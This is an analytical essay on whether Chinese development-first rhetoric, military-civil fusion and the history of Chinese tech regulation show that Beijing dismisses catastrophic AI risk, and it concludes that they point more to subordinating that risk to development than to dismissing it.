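# Chinese development-first rhetoric and military-civil fusion as evidence that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk

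## What does it mean to say that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk?

China and the United States lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each worries about falling behind the other. People in Western debates about the dangers of AI often assume that China's leaders do not believe it could cause a catastrophe, or do not much care. They tend to cite a Chinese policy slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, the policy of linking China's civilian economy and research to its defence sector (known as military-civil fusion), the state's investment targets for AI, and its mass surveillance of its citizens.

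In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes allows, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the passage and doubts much of the thinking around it, arguing that Americans who say "but China" keep mistaking stated ambitions for achievements. Amodei's argument does not strictly require China to dismiss catastrophic risk, since a China that feared it might race too. But Beijing would probably have to share that fear for there to be anything to negotiate about.

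### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The cause could be misuse, such as terrorists using a model to help design a pathogen, an accident, or a system that escapes the control of the people running it. Loss of control is a narrower idea, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In October 2023, a group of scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of computer science's Turing Award, described the extreme case as large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Yao is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China.

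In September 2024, a technical committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework that lists the risks of AI. The last and most dramatic entry describes a loss of control in which AI acquires resources by itself, reproduces, and ends up "seeking to compete with humans for control", as translated in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). Most of the listed risks are more ordinary, such as invented facts, discrimination, crime and leaks of state secrets.

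Some writers stretch the term "catastrophic risk" further to include repression. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) follows the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton in including AI that helps authoritarian regimes manipulate information and shape public opinion. That harm is serious, but under a definition this wide, China would count as dismissing catastrophic risk because the state censors on purpose, even if it also feared an AI system it could not switch off.

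### One word for safety and security

A Chinese official who says *anquan* (安全) may mean either safety or security, because Chinese uses one word for both. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains, roughly, that English speakers talk of safety when something might fail by itself, as an aircraft or a reactor might, and of security when they fear an attacker.

Senior Party leaders have said for years that China must ensure AI is "*anquan*, reliable and controllable". *Anquan* can mean either safety or security. If it means safety, the phrase is a technical requirement that AI systems work as intended and that their operators can stop them. If it means security, the phrase is about national power, and requires that AI not expose the state to its enemies and that China, rather than a foreign supplier, control the technology. Sheehan thinks the context favoured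 the second reading. A Western reader who saw only the translation "safe" would misunderstand what the leaders had promised.

Translators have rendered the Chinese word *anquan* as both "security" and "safety". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI *anquan* the English title "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper". Five years later, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, and the official English version, which Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* sets beside the Chinese, uses "safety".

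State security in China also has a political sense, which includes protecting the Party's hold on power, as Decoding China's *Security* explains. This sense shapes the rules for AI. Standards the CAC released in March 2025 require developers to write at least 2,000 test questions for their models and update them at least monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity". China Media Project takes this as a warning to Western researchers who believe Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging.

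The warning is fair for those standards, but *anquan* doesn't always mean censorship, and the surrounding text sometimes shows which meaning is intended. Sheehan notes that the Central Committee's 2024 clause appears in a subsection on public security governance, among passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, while a separate section covers generative AI and online opinion. He concludes that the clause is about large-scale threats to the public rather than chatbots saying the wrong thing, though he leaves open which threats the Party had in mind. Where the context doesn't make the meaning clear, "safety/security" is the better translation because it keeps the ambiguity.

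### Who speaks for China

The Party leadership, meaning Xi Jinping, the Politburo, and the Central Committee in its formal decisions, outranks everyone else. Rank matters even when the wording barely changes. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published a set of ethical norms, including that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan treats this as soft law from one ministry that did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi gave the idea the leadership's endorsement by putting nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative.

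Below the Party leadership is the State Council, the government's executive branch, headed by the premier. Its five-year plans usually carry more weight than a minister's remark because they shape budgets and officials' incentives for years. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), most of the ministers who mentioned AI at the legislature's March 2026 session restated the plan or the premier's annual report, adding little. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, was a bit more informative, singling out safety as a point to "especially emphasize". The CAC can block a product, since companies must file public models with it before launch, but the 2024 framework from its technical committee is not binding law. The Foreign Ministry addresses foreigners. In September 2026, its spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about calls for an AI slowdown by complaining of "fearmongering",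 as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports. He was giving China's diplomatic line, which doesn't show how dangerous the leadership privately thinks AI is.

Scholars have more influence on Chinese policy than a Western reader might expect. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and Sheehan thinks senior scientists often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts, while Chinese business leaders have a weaker one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, among the important figures. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory in Shenzhen, has led a Politburo study session on AI. Because these people advise but don't make the decisions, their warnings show that the argument has reached people close to power, not that the leadership has accepted it. Company pledges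 are even weaker evidence of what the government believes, because companies have customers and regulators to please.

### The assumption in its strongest form

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the fullest published case for this view in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, May 2023). They begin with Chernobyl, an obscure power station where a flawed reactor and official bungling caused the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War while the world was watching the arms race. They argue that an AI disaster might happen in a similar way, and that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China" because of the country's blithe attitude to technological risk, reckless ambition, and habit of mismanaging crises.

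As evidence of this attitude, Drexel and Kelley cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. They attribute the gap to censorship, arguing that the state suppresses news of accidents, so the public never learns from them and continues to view technology favorably. They also quote the Chinese technology executive Kai-Fu Lee as saying that Beijing accepts AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

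Drexel and Kelley cite four facts to show how much China has riding on AI. It aims to be the world's premier centre of AI innovation by 2030, invests tens of billions of dollars a year in the sector, has made AI central to its military modernization, and increasingly relies on it for surveillance and repression. They suggest that these stakes will make Beijing hurry, and that a challenger trying to overtake an established power usually tolerates more risk than the incumbent does. The four facts show a motive for recklessness, but not that Chinese leaders have considered a catastrophe and dismissed the risk. Inferring dismissal from motive depends on the general claim about challengers, for which the article gives little evidence beyond China's own history of rushed projects.

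Drexel and Kelley deliberately put aside the most extreme fears and write mostly about catastrophes other than loss of control, such as market crashes, cyberattacks that spread too far, and the case of drug researchers whose AI system designed 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours. They concede that China's AI drive had not yet produced any crises, and that disasters could happen anywhere, with the United States at high risk because it leads the field. They also anticipate the objection that China regulates AI more readily than the United States does, and answer that much of that regulation exists to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime.

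In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that few people inside China were speaking out about the dangers of AI, and she asked of China's support for international standards, "Is it all for show?" Drexel was more cautious and thought it was unclear how much influence Chinese writers on AI safety had.

Later versions of the view differ from theirs and from one another. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that China "doesn't fret as much about AI as an existential threat". He argues that Chinese companies, because they have less computing power and slower progress, believe AI is still a long way from being able to improve itself beyond human control, and that policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of leaders, dependence on chatbots and social unrest. Chan does see limited signs of change, including a mention by Xi of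 "loss of control" in July 2026. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) is harsher and traces the largest risks of Chinese AI to the nature of the Communist Party. But its main concern is that the Party might deliberately use powerful AI for cyberattacks, espionage and censorship, which is compatible with China's leaders being afraid of losing control of the technology.

### Dismissal, subordination and mismanagement

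Writers on this subject tend to confuse three claims. Dismissal is the claim that China's leaders do not believe in catastrophic AI risk or do not care about it. Subordination is the weaker claim that they take the risk seriously but rank it below catching up with the United States. Mismanagement is the claim that China would handle the risk badly, whatever its leaders believe.

Someone can put development ahead of catastrophic AI risk without dismissing the risk. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, Gao Wen rejected American calls to slow down, saying "Development is paramount". But Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he also wanted any restrictions to target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. In a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves past human intelligence, he and his colleagues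 wrote that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao believes in the danger but doesn't think it justifies a general slowdown.

Evidence that China mismanaged a risk can even be evidence that it didn't dismiss that risk. Drexel and Kelley write that the Chinese government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak, invested $850 million in public health mechanisms meant to prevent another cover-up, and then handled COVID-19 much as it had handled SARS. This serious failure is a good reason to doubt Beijing's competence in an emergency, but a government that didn't care about epidemics would have been less likely to spend the $850 million.

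The difference matters in practice because a government that has subordinated safety to the race might become more cautious if its rival also slowed down, while one that dismisses the danger would not have that reason to. If the problem is mismanagement, assurances from China's leaders are not very useful, and outsiders would do better to monitor Chinese laboratories and plan for accidents, which is part of what Drexel and Kelley recommend.

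### When a fact counts as evidence

A fact is evidence that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk only if we would be less likely to see it from a government that took the risk seriously. China spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. A government that dismissed the risk would do this, but so would one that took the risk seriously and feared American dominance more. The spending is therefore very weak evidence of dismissal, however large it is.

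According to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, China requires companies to register their models and get approval before release, but does not legally require them to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A government seriously worried about misuse would be somewhat more likely to require such tests, especially when it already has the means to enforce them. The gap is therefore at least slight evidence that China dismisses the risk. How strong that evidence is depends partly on whether other governments, particularly the American one, have the same gap.

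The same test applies to reassuring evidence. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a British summit in November 2023. A worried government would sign, but an indifferent one might well have signed too, because the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone and China, as Sheehan notes, feared that other countries would shut it out of international rule-making.

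If a desire to catch up with the United States explains the slogan, the investment targets and much of the military programme, then counting them as three separate signs of indifference to catastrophic risk overstates the evidence.

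## Where does the slogan "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" come from, and what does it mean?

Of the four facts that Western observers cite, the slogan comes closest to Chinese officials stating their priorities in their own words. The main official text that contains it is about China's national security as a whole, from grain supplies to the property market, and the slogan's meaning depends a good deal on the surrounding text. An American who reads it in an article about AI will probably mistake it for China's policy on AI.

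### The wording

The Chinese slogan is 不发展是最大的不安全, literally "not developing is the greatest un-*anquan*". Sheehan translates it as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The state broadcaster's English service, CGTN (2025), used "the failure to develop is the greatest insecurity", which is closer to the original because the Chinese has no word for "threat". *Anquan* means both security and safety, so a translator could also write "not developing is the most unsafe thing". That version would sound like a retort to AI safety researchers, but nothing in the official text suggests that the drafters meant it as one.

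The slogan means that nothing endangers a country as much as failing to develop. It also has a positive form, "development is the greatest security", which means that nothing protects a country as well as development does. Neither form means that faster development is always safer, so using the slogan against a particular precaution, such as six months of testing before a model's release, requires a separate argument.

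### Who has used it, and about what

The most authoritative text containing the exact sentence seems to be *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"), a white paper that the State Council Information Office published on 12 May 2025. It states the position of the whole government, though it ranks below a speech by Xi or a decision of the Central Committee. The sentence opens a passage on "high-quality development", the Party's term for growth that relies more on technology and productivity than on rising investment. The white paper then argues that China weakens the foundations of its own security when development and reform stall. The passage is not about AI, which the white paper discusses elsewhere.

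Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, used the positive form of the slogan in a 2024 speech to fellow economists. An English version appears in Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*. Zhang had recently attended a meeting on the economy chaired by Premier Li Qiang, so he has some access as an adviser, but he doesn't make policy, and he wasn't talking about AI either.

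There is less evidence of the slogan being applied to AI. Sheehan writes that scholars and policy advisers often invoke it when they discuss AI policy, but he doesn't name any. One adviser, Gao Wen, made a similar point in Hong Kong when he said that development is paramount. No published speech by Xi or decision of the Central Committee seems to apply the slogan to AI. An unpublished speech might, since the Party often publishes its leaders' speeches long after they are given.

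Xi's statements on AI combine a fear of falling behind with a call for oversight. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he told the leadership to "face the gaps squarely, redouble our efforts" and promote AI innovation, and in the same sentence to improve the systems for overseeing AI. Zhu Qichao, in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, quotes the passage at the start of his argument for doing both. His support for oversight may be surprising, since he directs a think tank at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university.

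### From Deng to Xi

The idea goes back to Deng Xiaoping, who opened up China's economy after 1978 and declared in 1992 that development is "the hard truth" (发展才是硬道理). The Party came to judge local leaders by how fast their economies grew. In an introduction to a chapter from a Party training manual, the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* cites another slogan of the time, that development is the solution to all of China's problems. It explains that as long as the rest of the world was willing to trade, the Party saw no difference between making China richer and making it more secure.

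Xi Jinping kept Deng's idea and added to it. On 15 April 2014 he introduced what the Party calls the holistic approach to national security, which requires officials to treat threats to the economy, the political system and ideology as seriously as military ones. A month later he told a summit on Asian security in Shanghai that, for most Asian countries, development was the greatest security and the "master key" to the region's security problems. This is the slogan in positive form, though Xi was speaking to foreign governments about conflict in Asia. *习近平安全观及其时代价值*, a study by Sun, a professor at Shanghai's Party school, treats development as the master key to Xi's whole view of security.

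At a symposium on cybersecurity in April 2016, Xi called security the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security, and he wanted the two to advance together. He put neither goal first in this speech, which is closer to the subject of AI than the Shanghai one.

The Party turned this pairing into a standing formula, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which entered economic planning documents in the late 2010s. Jie, in *理论视野下的安全与发展*, identifies 29 October 2020 as an important date, when the Central Committee made the formula part of the guiding thought for the next five-year plan. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, writes in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026) that the 2026–2030 plan must also follow it. His article appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal.

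Over these years the emphasis moved towards security. The Party's propaganda department and the office of its National Security Commission wrote the 2022 training manual. According to the Center's editors, it has a whole chapter on the formula because so many officials struggled to apply it. The manual says that development and better living standards "are not everything". Officials used to rely on development to advance security, and now they must also use security to protect development. The government's white paper extends Deng's line that development is a hard truth, adding that "security is also a hard truth". So the slogan belongs to a body of doctrine that the Party built partly to correct the habit of pursuing growth at any cost.

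But more attention to security doesn't necessarily mean more attention to AI accidents. The manual heavily emphasizes the risk of foreign powers cutting off China's supplies, and the Center's editors think the overriding aim is development that makes China self-sufficient. The white paper puts political security, meaning the Party's hold on power, first. An official could follow the formula faithfully without thinking about an AI system that escapes control.

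The formula also has no rule for trading development against security. The economists Chen Jian and Guo Guanqing (2023), in *统筹发展和安全的政治经济学解析*, describe the aim as a "dynamic balance" and attribute China's advantage in achieving it to the Party's leadership of the economy. In practice, this means the leadership decides where the balance lies.

### Why the Party treats backwardness as a danger

Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School traces this fear to the last decades of the Qing dynasty in *Shooting the Suns* (The Ideas Letter). European powers and then Japan were carving up China, and its weak navy exposed it to repeated defeats. Many intellectuals blamed Chinese culture, but the reformer Kang Youwei, who had travelled widely abroad, thought that Europe's strength had "nothing to do with philosophy" and came from material power. He wanted the state to send students abroad to bring back modern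 science, then apply it to industry and the armed forces. In Bequelin's view, Deng prescribed the same thing a century later.

Later events sustained the fear of being behind. The Gulf War of 1991 showed Chinese officers that their army was, as one Chinese military expert put it, "decades behind the Americans". In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips to slow its progress in AI, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said America needed "as large a lead as possible". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to think being behind was dangerous, because the leading country had said it meant to keep China behind.

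The training manual calls China's dependence on foreign technology the "Achilles' heel" of its economy, and the white paper admits that foreigners still control some of the core technologies China needs. Zhu applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that AI can greatly widen the gap in power between states, and that a country that relies on others for it may become more vulnerable.

Stagnation would also threaten the Party at home. The Center's editors argue that economic growth saved Chinese communism when other communist governments were buckling under stagnant economies. Bequelin calls economic development the Party's "ultimate social pacifier".

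This history would be the same whether or not AI is dangerous. A leader convinced that AI might escape human control would still remember 1991 and still need foreign chips.

### What the sentence does and doesn't claim

Taken literally, the slogan ranks failing to develop above all other threats to security, but it doesn't deny that the others exist. The white paper contains a long list of them and remarks that China has had no fewer problems since it developed than before. It says that AI and other frontier technologies bring risks that are hard to foresee, and it calls many technologies double-edged swords. It also promises faster legislation on AI and describes building a system to regulate and assess AI safety/security. Its main passages on AI do not mention people losing control of it.

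Even the word "greatest" is weaker than it looks. In the white paper, the government calls high-quality development its "first task" and national security its "top-priority matter". The preface opens by stating that, among the great matters of state, "security is essential", as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. The passage immediately after the one on failing to develop explains that high-quality development is impossible without high-level security, so the same page could also supply a slogan for the opposite view.

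The slogan also compares developing with not developing, rather than fast development with slower development. A country that held back one dangerous model while building up the rest of its AI industry would hardly have failed to develop. A big enough AI disaster might well stop development, so the slogan gives some reason to prevent one. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), an essay responding to Western scientists' calls for a pause, similarly presents steady development as the purpose of controlling AI's risks. The white paper comes close to this in instructing officials to guard especially against any risk that could delay or interrupt China's national rejuvenation, the Party's name for its overall goal. It doesn't explicitly include an AI catastrophe among those risks, although one plainly would qualify.

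### What people use it for

People often use the slogan to argue against someone else's view. In 2024 the economist Zhang Ming used it against what he called "pan-securitization", the tendency to turn every issue into a security issue. He suspected that whenever China concentrated on growth, the American government might stir up tension to distract it, and he compared this with the "Star Wars" missile defence programme that Washington had aimed at the Soviet Union. He recommended more flexible diplomacy, including better relations with Western countries, and more room for private business. He was arguing against excessive fear of the West rather than for an arms race.

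Officials have taken up parts of the same complaint. In the white paper's bilingual edition, the Chinese government (2025) opposes "overstretching the concept of national security", by which it means other countries' trade restrictions as well as any excess at home. It also describes China's right to develop as a red line and condemns the misuse of export controls. At the United Nations, China's ambassador Zhang Jun called development the key to resolving the global security crisis, according to Xinhua's *Development holds key to unraveling global security crisis*. He was asking for more attention to poor countries and for care over how rich countries' monetary and trade policies affect them.

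The slogan's obvious target in AI policy is heavy regulation. Anyone who thinks a rule will slow Chinese companies down can call the delay a security problem, which is useful when addressing a leadership preoccupied with security. The Center's editors can't tell whether the training manual's security arguments are the real reasons for economic policies or an easy way to rally a reluctant bureaucracy and a "security minded General Secretary". The same doubt applies to advisers who quote the slogan about AI. They expect it to be persuasive, but they may or may not believe it.

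Other people close to the state weigh development and security differently. Xu Yao, a researcher at Fudan University, gives the two equal space in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), warning that risks could spiral out of control if innovation outruns governance and that poor governance could stifle innovation. The article appeared in *Beijing Review*, which presents China to foreigners, so its balance is partly politeness toward those readers.

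Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further in an interview with a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Its editors say the interview is about why safety should be the top priority, and add that the views are not necessarily theirs.

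Party vocabulary can even support arguments for caution. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, starts from "bottom-line thinking", a Party term for preparing for the worst, and uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI accident, as Drexel and Kelley did from Washington. Weng recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and redundancy so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. Neither Zeng nor Weng speaks for the leadership. But a state newspaper printed an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", which would be odd if the slogan were a settled Party ruling that AI development comes before everything else.

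### Does it show dismissal?

The argument that the slogan shows China dismisses catastrophic AI risk rests on the word "greatest". Someone who seriously thought AI might kill much of humanity, or permanently end human control, would find it hard to call slow technological progress a greater danger. So an adviser who quotes the slogan when discussing AI presumably thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, or has never given it much thought. The slogan also gives officials a standing reason to override caution. Every precaution takes time, and if lost time threatens security, an official who wants to skip a precaution has an orthodox argument for doing so, whatever the risk. Sheehan thinks the phrase does ensure that catching up in AI remains one of the Party's top priorities.

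The slogan would be strong evidence that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk if Xi had used it to answer a warning about loss of control, but there is no public record of him doing so. The white paper ranks stagnation above a general list of dangers, and there is no sign that "greatest" was meant as a comparison with human extinction. A government that took catastrophic AI risk very seriously would probably have included the same sentence in a document about national security, alongside the same promises to regulate AI.

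Gao Wen fears catastrophe and still puts development first. An adviser who shares his fear might believe that American companies will build dangerous AI whatever China does. On that view, holding back would leave most of the danger in place and also make China dependent on a hostile power. The adviser could reasonably conclude that falling behind is a greater threat than the part of the AI danger that China could prevent. That may be a mistake, particularly if Chinese restraint would make American restraint more likely. Sheehan expects safety work to grow along with the effort to catch up, which makes sense if people believe that catastrophe and falling behind are both real dangers.

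The slogan is therefore much stronger evidence that China puts catastrophic AI risk second to development than that it dismisses the risk. Advisers who use it about AI are putting the race with the United States first, drawing on a doctrine that the leadership endorses in general terms. Even so, the evidence is modest, because the advisers are mostly anonymous and no top leader has publicly applied the slogan to AI. Chen Yixin comes nearer than most to a senior official's view. As Lau (2025) summarises his argument, rapid progress in AI is changing the distribution of power and the way states govern, so China must prepare for trouble by developing faster and by protecting the Party's politics and ideology. The danger he describes is mostly political.

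The slogan by itself is weak evidence that China would mismanage AI risk, but the Party's habit of rewarding growth may be better evidence. The political scientists Joseph Fewsmith and Gao Xiang, whom the Center's editors quote, found that officials rewarded for economic growth neglected health care, education and the environment, partly because growth was easier to measure. Officials told to build up an AI industry could neglect safety in the same way, whatever Xi believes about losing control of AI. The Party has tried to change these incentives, and Lau reports that Jiangxi province now includes security in its officials' performance reviews. But the reviews cover the security of the state and the Party, so an official could get full marks without checking whether anyone can switch off a local company's model.

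## When development and control conflicted, which did Beijing choose?

China's leaders have had to choose between growth and control over technology companies several times since 2017. In 2021 they chose control and dismantled much of an industry worth about $100 billion. In 2023, with the economy in trouble, they gave up some control. If they believed literally that nothing was worse than failing to develop, they would give up control whenever it got in the way of growth.

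### Four periods since 2017

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains these swings by arguing that China's leaders use technology to drive growth when they think the country is technologically weak, and tighten the Party's control when they think it is strong.

The "Go-Go Era" began with the government's 2017 AI plan and lasted until early 2020. The economy grew around 6.5 percent a year, officials thought China was still catching up, and they invested in AI while regulating it very little. In the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022, the economy recovered quickly from the first COVID-19 lockdown, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. Many in the Party concluded that China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI and was in a position to discipline its technology companies.

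The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. During the "Catch-Up Era", which lasted until early 2025, regulators relaxed some rules to help Chinese companies close the gap. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones, and the "Crossroads Era" began. Singer and Sheehan chose the name because renewed confidence in Chinese technology gave the leadership a reason to tighten regulation, while the weak economy gave it a reason to hold off.

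This theory rests on very few cases, with one clear tightening and one clear loosening before 2025. Confidence and growth rose and fell together in those years, so it is hard to tell which one the leadership was responding to. Either way, policy changed with circumstances, which it wouldn't have done if leaders always put development first.

### The crackdown of 2020–22

At the last minute, regulators stopped Ant Group, a financial technology company, from listing its shares. They fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies also took seats on some technology companies' boards.

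Private tutoring fared worse. According to Mint's *How China’s AI policies avoid painful past tech crackdowns*, the government forced academic tutoring companies to become nonprofits in 2021 and barred them from raising money on the stock market. Companies such as New Oriental and TAL lost billions of dollars in market value. Officials wanted to reduce pressure on children and education costs for their families. The same year, they limited most minors to an hour of video games on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

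A government that put growth above everything else would not have cracked down on tutoring and video games. But Beijing was not relying on tutoring to catch up with the United States, and an official could sincerely believe that neither industry was part of the "high-quality development" the Party says it wants. The crackdown is therefore weaker evidence about what the leadership would do if control threatened a technology it considered strategic.

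The leadership also thought the economy could withstand tighter control. It grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and technology companies' high valuations suggested that the country could absorb some disruption. According to Singer and Sheehan, officials were so confident in Chinese AI that they believed strict regulation would not slow it much.

### Rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

During the same period, the CAC wrote China's first major rules for AI products. By then hundreds of millions of Chinese people were using platforms such as Douyin, where an algorithm selects what each person sees and could push aside the Party's chosen news stories. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, companies had to disclose more about how their algorithms worked, give users some control over personalization, and promote "positive energy" and socialist values. The rules also targeted addiction,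 discrimination and the use of personal data to charge customers different prices, according to Mint.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media, followed in January 2023. They required companies to label AI-generated content, register users of deepfake services under their real names, and get approval for some applications. The CAC feared that convincing fakes would make it harder to control what people believed.

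Many of these provisions, such as the one on "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. Still, platforms did add a way to turn recommendations off. Companies also had to register their algorithms with the CAC, which gave its officials experience with AI developers and a registration system they could later reuse for chatbots.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

On 11 April 2023, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). Under the draft, in DigiChina's translation, generated content "shall be true and accurate", and providers are responsible for ensuring the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data.

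No developer of a large language model could have complied. These models learn from far more text than anyone could check, and a diverse collection inevitably includes falsehoods and fiction. They generate text by predicting likely words, so they can produce false statements even when the training text is accurate.

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing softer wording. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Singer and Sheehan call the resistance unprecedented and say the final text, published in July, reflected many of the experts' suggestions. The table compares the draft with the final rules, using the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

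| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take "effective measures" to increase them |
| Research and development | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the public |
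| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Users' identity | Providers must collect real identity information | No such requirement in these rules |
| Prohibited output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline |
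| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers | No fixed amount, though regulators can suspend the service |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values | Must uphold core socialist values |

The accuracy requirements changed the most, from a guarantee to a duty to try, while the political requirements survived almost intact. Some of the other concessions were smaller than they look. The draft based its identity requirement on the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force, and a chatbot that discusses politics with the public can presumably influence public opinion. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2023) suggests that the remaining vagueness might be deliberate, since it left room for later guidance.

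Even the softer rules slowed companies down. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan says that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators finished the rules and worked through the first approvals. These approvals were essentially licences then, but have since become more like registration. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* reports his view that the testing requirements also drove some companies away from generative AI. The delays came while China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so they are better evidence than the tutoring ban that Beijing would slow a strategic technology for the sake of control.

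The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), by contrast, argues that the rules offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry and coordinate the people who can help it grow. The July text partly supports her, since it encourages shared computing resources and public training data and puts "equal emphasis on development and security". But rules that mainly signal support don't usually delay products for months. The rules could encourage the industry as a whole while making each company wait until its chatbot was politically safe.

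Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese expert on AI law, clearly applied the development slogan to AI when she used it as the title of an analysis of the shift towards softer regulation. She was writing about a dispute over burdensome rules on data and content, and neither version of those rules contained safeguards specifically against losing control of AI.

### Why regulators gave way

The economy had grown by only 3.1 percent in 2022, its second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, between the draft and the final rules, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Property developers were in distress, and some local governments could not pay salaries. In late 2022, soon after the American chip restrictions began, people had protested in the streets against COVID-19 lockdowns.

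In these conditions growth was also a way of keeping order, so the leadership could relax its rules without caring any less about the Party's hold on power. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, signed the July rules second, after the CAC. The order of signatures is one measure of a Chinese agency's influence, and Singer and Sheehan take the NDRC's rise as a sign that the Party had found policies focused only on control economically unsustainable.

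The April draft fits their theory poorly, because the CAC wrote it when China's economy was weak and the country had just discovered that it was behind. They reply that the regulators at first followed an established habit. That is plausible, but if so, the CAC and its critics wanted different things, and "Beijing" chose only in the sense that the critics won part of the argument.

The Party may also have decided that chatbots were less dangerous than it first thought. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one user at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan does less political damage than a social media post that millions see. If that was the reason, regulators gave up little control that they still wanted. The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. That increase would fit either this explanation or a wish to help the industry.

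### The AI law that has not arrived

The State Council planned a broader law while the CAC was still revising its rules. Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) notes that the council's legislative plan for 2023 included a draft AI law, and the 2024 plan did too. In April 2025 Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the national legislature's law committee, told a forum that a comprehensive law was not immediately urgent, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). The State Council's 2025 plan then replaced the draft law with a vaguer promise of legislation for AI's "sound development".

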